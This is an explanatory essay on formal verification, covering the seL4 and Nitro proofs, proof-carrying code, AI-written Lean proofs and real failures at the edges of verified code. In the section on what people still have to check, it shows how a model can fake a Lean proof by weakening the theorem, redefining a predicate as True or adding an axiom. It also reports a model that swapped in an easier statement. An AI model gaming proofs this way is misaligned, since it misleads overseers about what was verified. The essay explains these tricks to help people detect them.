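A successful check covers only one output of the compiler. If the developers change the kernel, the compiler or its settings, they have to run the check again. Compiler faults do happen, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a system call that GCC 14.2 compiled incorrectly for RISC-V processors.

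### What people have proved about seL4

The seL4 proofs cover different properties on different processors. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two proofs that the team completed in 2026:

| Processor and version | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code follows the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
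| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor version | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, since 2021 | Announced in 2021, not on the current list |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| Arm, real-time version | In progress | No | No |

The first 2026 result concerns the real-time version of seL4, which limits each thread's processor time. Heiser had expected its verification in 2027, but by July 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, had proved its functional correctness on RISC-V. According to the release notes, this work and the unfinished proof for 64-bit Arm uncovered several of the faults that the release fixes. Correctly accounting for threads' processor time doesn't guarantee that a control loop meets its deadline, because the kernel itself takes time.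 Heiser's group has separately calculated an upper limit for that time on open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The other 2026 result is the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced after the July release. According to Barry (2026) of Proofcraft, the security proofs for this processor had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time. Their contents sit in hardware registers and may remain there when the kernel switches to another program. That program could then read what the previous one left behind, a kind of leak that noninterference excludes.

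Only the Sabre Lite board has an unbroken chain of proofs from the security properties down to the machine code, and only without floating-point support. The status of 64-bit RISC-V is unclear. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the proof of its machine code to May 2021, but the current list doesn't include it. The minutes of a September meeting (seL4 Foundation, 2023) record that the machine-code check was failing. The members suspected the tools but could not exclude a compiler bug, and one proposed publishing the next release without the check. A company that needs this guarantee should run the check on its own build instead of relying on the 2021 announcement.

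All the seL4 proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Lewis (2024) states this limit in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, in a footnote to the slogan "The world’s most highly assured operating system kernel". The proofs assume that nothing interferes with a kernel call while it runs, but a second processor core could change the same data partway through. The team is now working on a multikernel, in which each processor core runs its own copy of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

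The security theorems depend on how the designer configures the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of threads that the scheduler runs at separate times. If the invoice company put its tool and the component with the signing key in the same domain, the confidentiality theorem would not apply between them.

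The first user process, which hands out memory and permissions, can make such a mistake on its own. On the Sabre Lite board, a verified program can do this job. The designer writes a plan of which component may access what, and the program sets up the system to match. This removes the risk that faulty setup code fails to follow the plan, but the plan can still be wrong.

The seL4 Foundation reports that, since 2009, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified versions of the kernel and in the parts that were assumed to be correct in the proofs. This record comes from the kernel's own maintainers and excludes mistakes in the specification. Still, largely the same people wrote the verified and unverified code, so the contrast suggests that the proofs made a difference.

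The Foundation also cites an independent test of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers spent about six CPU-years trying to make it produce wrong code. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool found no such error.

### What Amazon has proved about Nitro

Amazon's model and proofs come to about 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. They are about a program written in μRust, a subset of Rust that the team defined for this purpose. μRust leaves out features such as traits, which let different types of data share an interface, and dynamic dispatch, which chooses the version of a function while the program runs. The team defined the meaning of each remaining construct directly in the logic of Isabelle/HOL. Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler among the proofs' assumptions, so Nitro has no counterpart to the machine-code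 proof for the Sabre Lite board.

Amazon's descriptions of what the proofs cover differ. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the team had proved that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", and that the proofs ran to 260,000 lines. At general availability in 2026, Saidi wrote that the verification covered the hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Becker and colleagues also list power management for guests, various utility calls and part of the handling of aborts, which are exceptions that occur when, for example, a guest touches memory it cannot access.

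The proofs grew by 70,000 lines in the meantime, so their coverage is unlikely to have shrunk. Becker and colleagues also use the phrase "for all operations" in the same abstract that lists what is still missing, so the phrase most likely means all the operations the team has specified and verified so far. The narrower description is the one to rely on.

The unverified operations matter more than their share of the code suggests. Saidi limits the guarantee to sequences of events that the verification covers. Each step in the proof for a sequence relies on facts that the earlier steps preserved, such as that no two guests share private memory. If an unverified operation, such as attaching a network card, made one of these facts false, the proofs about all later steps would no longer apply. For such operations, customers depend on Amazon's testing and code review.

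Hypercalls can overlap on the Graviton5 processor, which has 192 cores, but the high-level specification treats each one as a single, indivisible step. This is accurate only if the engine's locks keep simultaneous calls from interfering with each other. Mulligan reports that the team proved the locks correct with two other verification tools, Iris and Verus. But code can still take the wrong lock or release one too early, even if the locks themselves are correct. Amazon Science leaves its account of concurrent code to a later article.

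Amazon published a white paper on the engine in 2026, which *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes as open for public review. Amazon Science refers readers to the white paper for the scope and assumptions of the proofs. Amazon has also released AutoCorrode, the general proof library behind the project. When the engine became generally available, outsiders could not yet inspect its source code or proofs, but Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties do so. seL4's code and proofs have been open source since 2014, so anyone can run them through Isabelle/HOL.

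## AI-written code that comes with a proof

In the systems described so far, specialists write the core and AI-written code stays in a sandbox. But a proof about a program is valid no matter who wrote the program. If a language model had produced the seL4 kernel, byte for byte, the same theorems would hold. The core could therefore accept code from anyone, as long as it comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can check.

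### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this rule for operating-system kernels, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) worked it out in more detail. One application was the packet filter, a short program that decides whether an application wants each message arriving from the network. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty one could then read or damage kernel memory. A digital signature would show who supplied the filter, but Necula considers that weak protection because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

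With proof-carrying code, the kernel accepts a filter as follows:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the condition that makes each one safe, and what must hold when the filter starts and when it returns.
2. The filter's author writes the machine code. A program called a verification-condition generator then computes a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
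3. The author proves the formula and sends the kernel the code and the proof together.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel loads the filter and runs it as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

The generator works backwards through the code, like the weakest-precondition calculation for `charge`. Suppose the policy lets a filter read only the packet, which is at least 64 bytes long. If the filter reads bytes 16 to 23, the formula is "if the packet has at least 64 bytes, bytes 16 to 23 lie inside it", which is easy to prove. If it reads bytes 100 to 107, the formula is false for short packets, so no proof exists. The filter's author can fix this by adding a test that stops the filter if the packet is shorter than 108 bytes.

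An attacker can't get code that violates the policy accepted by altering the code or the proof in transit. The check usually fails after such a change, and if it passes, the altered code still obeys the policy.

Necula's packet filters, written by hand in assembly language, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language that kernels commonly used. The kernel had to trust the policy, the formula generator and the proof checker, but not the author or the program that found the proof. The checker's rules were simple enough for a basic implementation to fit in a couple of pages of code. The formula generator can be much larger, and a bug in it could make the kernel check a proof of the wrong formula.

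The proof also guarantees only that the code complies with the policy, so a filter that discards every packet is safe by Necula's definition. Code that takes over one of the core's jobs therefore needs a proof of functional correctness, and often of confidentiality too.

Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size. For each loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, and good invariants are hard to find in general. He expected compilers to produce the proofs instead, by carrying simple properties such as type safety from the source code to the machine code. Language models are another source of invariants and proofs, including for properties that a compiler has no information about.

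### Why the checker need not trust the model

A proof assistant such as Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Models, search programs and people can all propose proofs. A small part of the assistant, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel), then checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If a model invents a rule or skips a case, the kernel rejects the proof, and the only loss is the time spent on it.

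*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) applies this to C programs. A language model suggests intermediate results, but the trusted computing base contains only the small kernels of the tools Rocq and Frama-C, so the guarantees hold whatever the model outputs. They do depend on the checkers being correct, and Buterin warns that Lean's implementation may have bugs. A second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

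### Assembly written by AI

Yoichi Hirai uses this separation in evm-asm, an attempt to build a verified version of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs the programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes letting AI agents write both RISC-V assembly code and the Lean proofs about it. He reports 200 to 600 code changes a day, many of which he approves on his phone once the automated checks have passed.

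Hirai chose assembly to avoid relying on a compiler. In future, Ethereum's developers want one computer to execute a block inside a zkVM, a system that produces a cryptographic proof, such as a STARK, that it ran a RISC-V program correctly. Other computers would check that proof instead of executing the block. The cryptographic proof covers only the machine code, so if a compiler mistranslated the source, the zkVM would produce a valid proof of the wrong result. Hirai considered CompCert, the verified C compiler, but its output runs 10 to 20% slower than optimised code from GCC 4, which he thinks is too slow for this purpose.

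The EVM's addition instruction, for example, works on 256-bit numbers, but RISC-V registers hold only 64 bits. The assembly code therefore splits each number into four parts and adds them from the lowest up, with carries, as in school arithmetic. It detects a carry by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added. (With single decimal digits, 7 + 5 leaves 2, which is smaller than 5, so there is a carry.) The whole addition takes 30 instructions.

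The specification is much shorter than the code. If the top two numbers on the stack are *a* and *b* before the code runs, then afterwards *a* + *b* has replaced *b* and the stack pointer has moved up by one number. About 20 lines of Lean prove that the code meets this specification. A reviewer has to understand the specification but can leave the machine to check the 30 instructions and the proof. Newer specifications in the project also limit the number of steps, which helps to set the fee for each instruction and rules out endless loops.

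Buterin wants to use the same division of labour for whole programs. One version would be optimized for speed and another for readability, and a proof would show that they behave identically. People would review the readable version and run the fast one. For the EVM, the readable version would be a second implementation in Lean. He concedes that ten provably equivalent EVMs could all contain the same fatal flaw, but he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's implementations.

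The project is far from finished. The team had proved 24 of 55 instructions according to the meeting summary *L1-zkEVM breakout #03, April 8, 2026*, and had specified and proved 110 according to *L1-zkEVM breakout #05, June 10, 2026*. Part of the increase may come from a change in how instructions are counted, because the project now lists 149 and counts each variant of the stack instructions separately.

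According to the project's README, *evm.asm*, as of November 2026 the developers had connected 91 instructions to a small interpreter but had proved specifications for only 13 of the 91 handlers that run them there. The code that decodes transactions and validates blocks had tests but no proofs. Its reference specification was the team's own translation of Ethereum's official specification. The developers call the translation untrusted because a proof that relies on it cannot reveal mistakes in it, and they are looking for an independent replacement.

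The evm-asm developers warn people not to use it for anything of value. They are also reconsidering their whole approach, which avoids a compiler, because the verified compiler for a language called Pancake looks promising.

### What people still have to check

Suppose the invoice company asks a model to write the part of its core that signs payment orders and to prove that it signs only for approved accounts. In Lean, the theorem might look like this:

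```
theorem only_approved (o : Order) :
  signs o = true → approved o.account
```

A model that cannot prove this has several ways to produce something that Lean accepts. It can change the statement by adding a condition such as `o.amount = 0`, so that the theorem covers only payments of nothing. It can leave the statement alone and change a definition:

```
def approved (a : Account) : Prop := True
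```

Now every account counts as approved and the theorem is trivial. Or it can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```
axiom accounts_ok (o : Order) : approved o.account
```

In each case, the kernel correctly confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but people have to decide whether those definitions and axioms are the right ones.

Buterin reports that Leanstral, a small open-weight model trained to write Lean, once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. He advises users to let the AI work alone for hours and then check only whether the final statement is the one they wanted. This check is much less work than reading the proof, but it may still take an expert, since he describes the final statement in his own example, about a hash-based signature scheme, as barely readable.

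Software can catch a substituted theorem statement if a person has written down the correct one first. Lean's reference manual describes a tool for this called the comparator. The user puts the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file. The comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run code while it is being built, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it checks the proof again with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge. Lean's developers recommend the comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

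The blockchain company Axiom used a comparator to verify parts of OpenVM, its zkVM. Sun (2026) explains in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* that when OpenVM makes a proof, it uses a circuit instead of calculating these hash functions directly. A circuit is a set of equations that the record of a correct calculation must satisfy. For example, a circuit can include the equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 to force a value *b* to be 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets this equation, every honest calculation still passes, so ordinary tests don't detect the mistake, but a dishonest user can set *b* to 5 and may be able to "prove" a false result. A missing equation of this kind in the cryptocurrency Zcash, disclosed in June 2026, could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins.

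Axiom's software extracted the equations from the production code into Lean. Its engineers based the reference specifications on the published standards for the two hash functions and compared them with those standards by hand. An AI agent then had to prove, for each circuit, that

for every record *t*, if *t* satisfies the equations, then output(*t*) = hash(input(*t*)).

A model might prove only that *some* record satisfies the equations and has the right output. This weaker statement would be true even if the circuit were missing an equation. The comparator would reject the proof because its statement differs from the reference.

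The comparison cannot show that the reference specification is right. Sun lists the extraction, the reference specification, the Lean kernel and the comparator as parts people must still trust. If the same model wrote both the proof and the challenge file, and nobody read the challenge file, the comparison would establish very little.

The method also works only where somebody can formally state what the code should do. A model could write the company's signing code along with a proof that it is correct, and the company could put that code in its core. Nobody has a formal definition of reading an invoice correctly, so the part of the tool that reads invoices has to stay at the edge.

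### How often AI succeeds

Until recently, even programs built to find proofs usually failed. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) cites reports that earlier systems for the Coq proof assistant proved roughly 12 to 48% of the theorems they attempted. The vericoding benchmark contains more than 12,000 problems that require writing both code and a proof from a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the pass rate in Lean was 27% when the benchmark was released.

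Small problems have since become easy for the best models. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) capped spending at $30 a problem and found little room left for improvement on benchmarks of single functions. Results on larger systems are more mixed. The table shows results from three papers. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a prover on theorems from the seL4 proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) used part of a Lean benchmark called VeriSoftBench. The tasks in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) concern system designs written in the language TLA+.

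| Test | Task | Success | Attempts and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, February 2026 | 660 theorems from the existing proof | 341 (52%) | Up to 256 attempts per theorem |
| VeriSoftBench, October 2026 | 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 | 100, or 89 without disallowed axioms | $135 in total |
| TLAPS-Bench, November 2026 | Prove or refute statements about system designs, with GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | Three attempts per task, $329 in total |

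The VeriSoftBench result shows why axioms need checking. Opus 5 solved every task under the benchmark's own rules, but 11 of its solutions relied on axioms that a stricter check did not allow. Using such an axiom is not necessarily cheating, because Lean users often add one that makes the kernel trust the result of compiled code. This enlarges the trusted computing base but usually does not make the theorem false. With extra tools, Opus 5 passed the stricter check on 96 tasks.

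Successful proofs in TLAPS-Bench averaged about 500 lines. The published totals imply that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 31 of 70 tasks at its highest effort setting and 25 at its lowest, and that the six additional solutions cost $231. The proofs cover designs, so a programmer could still implement a correct design incorrectly.

The seL4 result comes closest to the work of verifying a core. Extra attempts helped less and less, and going from 128 to 256 per theorem raised the number proved only from 330 to 341. Newer models might do better, but seL4's proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Proving half the theorems also does not verify half the kernel, because the final result depends on a chain of theorems and does not hold if any of them is left unproved.

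In *Automated Lemma Discovery*, the average cost per verification condition from a C program was about $0.48 on one benchmark and $1.20 on a harder one. Proofs this cheap could let developers afford a larger verified core. But people had already written the statements to be proved in these tests, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can write a good specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

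In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their framework needs a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the model. The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate specification of harm in the physical world. A rule about which memory a program may read refers to a machine that people designed, but "do not hurt anyone" would require a model of human bodies and societies. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can be cautious, cover one narrow task and exclude particular dangers, and researchers can improve it over time. This answer is reasonable for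 a machine with a few well-understood ways to cause harm, but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance.

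## What a proof leaves out

A program can fail even though its proof is valid. The documented failures come from five sources:

- code that nobody verified, running beside the part that has a proof
- a specification that is missing, wrong or empty
- faults in the tools that translate the program or check the proof, or in the runtime underneath it
- hardware that behaves differently from its mathematical model
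- leaks through effects that the model does not include, such as timing.

### lean-zip

In February 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean with little human guidance. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes the work. Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, first wrote a readable Lean version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved theorems about the code. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves identically, was still in progress.

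The project, called lean-zip, took about 660 Claude sessions between 19 February and 22 April, according to CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*. The main theorem was ready when de Moura's article appeared on 28 February. For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level *l*, it states that

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

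The size limit is just an artifact of Claude's proof. De Moura explains that the proof used a bounded number of steps, which was enough to complete it. By June, the version shown in Lean (2026) let the caller choose the limit.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, although they compress nothing. Evidence that lean-zip produces the real zlib format therefore has to come from its tests and its other theorems. The main theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, so it doesn't cover what happens when an attacker sends a file that no compressor made.

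Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. In April 2026, kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, as reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib flaws. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory error in the library's own code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives.

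The error in the runtime is the same kind as the one in the first version of `charge`. When a program needs an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum does not fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then reads a file into them as if there were *n*. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header triggered this error. When kirancodes described it, the error affected every version of Lean 4 released so far, and a fix was pending.

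The crash happened in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking how long the file is. A tiny file whose header lists a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and abort. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the header first.

Both attacks go through that reader. Proving that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have stopped both in lean-zip, but the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs.

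The clean result for the rest of the library is modest evidence for the value of its theorems. The experiment mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean is designed to be memory-safe, so Lean code without any theorems might have done as well. The agent credited Lean's type system for the result. The main theorem adds a guarantee that data comes back intact, which a search for memory errors hardly tests.

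### Flaws at the edges of the verified part

Larger studies found flaws in similar places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers coordinate over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return incorrect results.

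*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) quotes a passage about researchers who spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified systems. According to the passage, they found none in the verified protocols. The bugs they did find were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to everything else. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of sending network packets, which relies on an unverified operating system. If the proof assumes something false about that system, its guarantee no longer holds.

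The random tests of CompCert mentioned earlier were part of a larger study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. CompCert's errors were in its unverified front end, as kirancodes notes. Its verified middle stage had none of the bugs found in that stage of all the other compilers, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

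Later versions of CompCert sometimes stopped with an internal error, according to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. CompCert's theorem covers only programs that the compiler finishes translating, so these errors don't contradict it. A guarantee that the compiler always finishes would require another theorem.

### Cryspen's cryptography

Cryspen develops two cryptographic libraries in Rust, libcrux and hpke-rs, and advertised libcrux as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

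Another concerned the number that hpke-rs uses to encrypt each message differently. The library derived it from a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages, so the numbers repeated. With one common cipher, repeated numbers let an attacker forge messages.

The other four flaws were in specifications and proofs. One concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers to *d* bits. To expand a shrunken number *x* again, the program multiplies it by 3329/2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest integer. Computers round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder, so the correct formula is

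(3329*x* + 2*ᵈ*⁻¹) / 2*ᵈ*.

Instead of 2*ᵈ*⁻¹, the specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the formula for compressing numbers. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 1, the specification gave 2496 instead of 1665.

The running code used the correct formula, so it did not match its specification, and a proof that they matched should have failed. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the build was set to accept the proof without checking it. The mistake had been there for 18 months. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, also found a lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and none of the project's automated checks turned them on, yet the documentation listed that part of the library as fully verified.

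On 12 February 2026, Cryspen replied to Kobeissi's first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist accepts that several bugs had been found in libcrux but writes that none had so far been found in verified code. He points to HACL\*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of supporting C code. In nine years, most of its bugs were in the supporting code. The developers twice found errors in the specifications.

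Symbolic Software reported the specification and proof errors the same day. Bhargavan's claim about the code is still partly defensible, because the running code was right in both places where the ML-KEM specification was wrong. His assurance that every change must "reverify all the code" is harder to reconcile with build settings that skipped some of the proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that strongly criticizes Cryspen, quotes him as later saying "we did not do great" about the company's security advisories. Symbolic Software isn't neutral either, since it carries out security audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the errors it reported.

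### True theorems about the wrong thing

SP1 Hypercube, like OpenVM, is a zkVM, so it produces cryptographic proofs of its computations. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the circuits for 62 RISC-V instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) went through the theorems and counted 51 complete and correct proofs.

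The bug in the title concerns the jump instruction JALR, which adds two numbers, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the lowest bit to zero. For a sum of 1001, the program should jump to address 1000, but SP1 rejected the jump because 1001 is not a multiple of 4. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it did not cover the inputs on which SP1 failed.

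The standard RISC-V test suite revealed the mistake. Programs with such a jump crashed the component that produces SP1's proofs. An attacker might have been able to use this to block the service, but the bug did not let anyone prove a false result. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

The theorem about SLTI, a comparison instruction, proved nothing. A copying mistake had given it two contradictory assumptions, that a certain value is 0 and that the same value is 1. Lean accepts any conclusion drawn from contradictory assumptions. The corrected theorem was easy to prove, which showed that the circuit was already correct.

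Six instructions for loading data depended on unfinished proofs. For four of them, the specification also described loading one byte instead of two or four. Three other instructions had no theorem. These nine, together with JALR and SLTI, make up the missing eleven.

A researcher found the SLTI and loading errors by having an AI agent list the assumptions and conclusion of every theorem and compare them with the RISC-V standard. This is a promising use of AI in verification, because Lean's kernel cannot check whether an assumption is reasonable.

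### Faulty tools

The lean-zip experiment exposed a fault in a runtime, but the tools that build and check proofs can also be wrong. Lean users can have the kernel trust compiled code by using a command called `native_decide`. In December 2025, a user found a bug that let this command prove a false statement, from which any other statement follows (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). A developer posted a fix the same day. Another participant remarked that `native_decide` was well known for such bugs.

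The Lean project lists several independently written kernels for rechecking proofs. But they could not have caught the runtime overflow, because the overflow was not a mistake in a proof.

Translation is another weak point. Cryspen's developers write Rust but prove theorems about a translation in the language F\*, which a tool called hax produces in 35 phases. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports three kinds of difference in meaning between the Rust code and its translation. If the translation changes a program's meaning, a correct proof about the F\* version may not hold for the Rust code that people run.

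### What seL4 and Nitro assume

The seL4 team publishes its own list of what could still go wrong. The table follows seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating limits |
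| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they don't change how the kernel behaves |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The team identified all the conditions that the kernel has to meet |
| Devices that write directly to memory | There are none, or they behave properly |
| Information channels (confidentiality only) | The model includes every channel through which information can leak |

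The assumption about virtual memory depends on human judgement. The team proved that the kernel meets certain conditions, but the proof checker cannot verify that the list of conditions is complete. seL4's developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality theorem still holds, but only for the channels in the model.

The team also assumes that the logic it uses is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs correctly, and it considers these assumptions much safer than the ones in the table. Engineers have reviewed the low-level code by hand, and the team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct.

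According to Amazon's white paper, the Nitro engine's proofs assume a correct Rust compiler, as mentioned earlier, and a processor that applies the stage-two translation tables as the model describes. If the processor let a virtual machine reach memory outside its tables, even a correct engine could not isolate that machine.

The hardware and its model can disagree because either one is wrong. libcrux has versions of its algorithms for AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. Its proofs use a description of these instructions as axioms. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports a mistake in this description that made the axioms false, although the processors were working properly. The fault can also be in the hardware. In an example from seL4, a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer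 apply.

### Why timing escapes the proof

Noninterference compares what an observer sees in two runs. If the formal model has no clock, that observer cannot see how long anything takes, so the theorem can be true while the real system leaks secrets through timing.

Suppose the invoice company's core asks for a six-digit code before it approves a new account number and compares each guess with the correct code like this:

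```
def matches(guess, code):
    for i in range(6):
        if guess[i] != code[i]: return False
    return True
```

Every wrong guess returns `False`, and in a model that leaves out time, an attacker learns nothing else. But the function stops at the first wrong digit, so on a real machine a guess takes slightly longer if its first digit is right. An attacker who can measure this difference can work out the digits one at a time. With six digits and ten options for each, that takes at most 60 guesses instead of up to a million.

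The usual remedy is constant-time programming, in which neither the path through the code nor the memory addresses it uses may depend on a secret. Here, the function would compare all six digits every time. But Bhargavan writes that compilers sometimes turn constant-time code into code that branches on a secret, and that Cryspen does not prove that its compiled libraries are free of such leaks.

Developers can avoid relying on a compiler by writing assembly code directly and proving properties of it. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM that is proven to meet its specification and to protect against timing attacks. It is as fast as comparable unverified code, and its developers were preparing it for use in Signal.

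A carefully written program can still leak information to an attacker's program running on the same hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. An attacker can fill part of the cache with his own data, wait while the victim's program runs, and then time how long it takes to read his data again. A slow read means the victim's program pushed the attacker's data out of the cache, which reveals something about the memory the victim used. Page tables don't prevent this, because the attacker reads only his own memory.

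*Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem by including time in the model. It describes its hardware one clock cycle at a time and compares it with an ideal system in which each isolated program, or enclave, has its own computer. The real hardware passes if its behaviour, seen from outside, matches the ideal system's in every cycle. When an enclave stops running, the ideal system discards that enclave's computer and keeps only what the specification lists. Any other leftover state that could leak information makes the proof fail, even if no known attack uses it.

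To meet this standard, the hardware gives enclaves access to memory in fixed turns, whether or not they need them, and wipes caches and similar components when it switches between enclaves. This wastes some capacity, because an enclave cannot use another enclave's unused turn.

The researchers built a small multicore RISC-V processor this way and proved its isolation in Coq. As far as they know, it was the first machine-checked proof of its kind. They did not try to prove that the processor computes correctly, and they left out many complications of commercial processors. The guarantee also does not cover physical effects such as power use, and it does not protect a program that reveals a secret through its own running time, as `matches` does.

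### How much to trust the word "verified"

On one reading of this evidence, proofs work where people apply them. The strongest support comes from the compiler tests and the long search through three distributed systems. In both, researchers looked hard for errors in the verified parts and found none. Proofs also catch mistakes that testing misses. Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations* reports that Apple and the company Galois found a missing step in an early version of a signature algorithm that conventional tests had missed.

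These results do not show that proofs are the best use of a limited budget. Jones (2017), in the same mailing-list discussion as Faria, objects that Fonseca and colleagues compared verified systems with unverified ones, when the fair comparison is with what other methods could achieve with the same resources. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. The objection may matter less if AI can write proofs cheaply, at least when somebody has already written a good specification.

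Another view is that the word "verified" can hide how little a proof covers, and libcrux and SP1 Hypercube strongly support this. In both projects, public claims went beyond the completed proofs. Readers could discover this only by checking build settings or the assumptions of individual theorems, which few customers can do.

The two readings are compatible because the first is about completed proofs and the second is about claims made for them. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in Cryspen's, but the projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and how consistently they ran the proofs. Good documentation helps testers decide where to look, but it doesn't remove an unverified parser or a timing leak.

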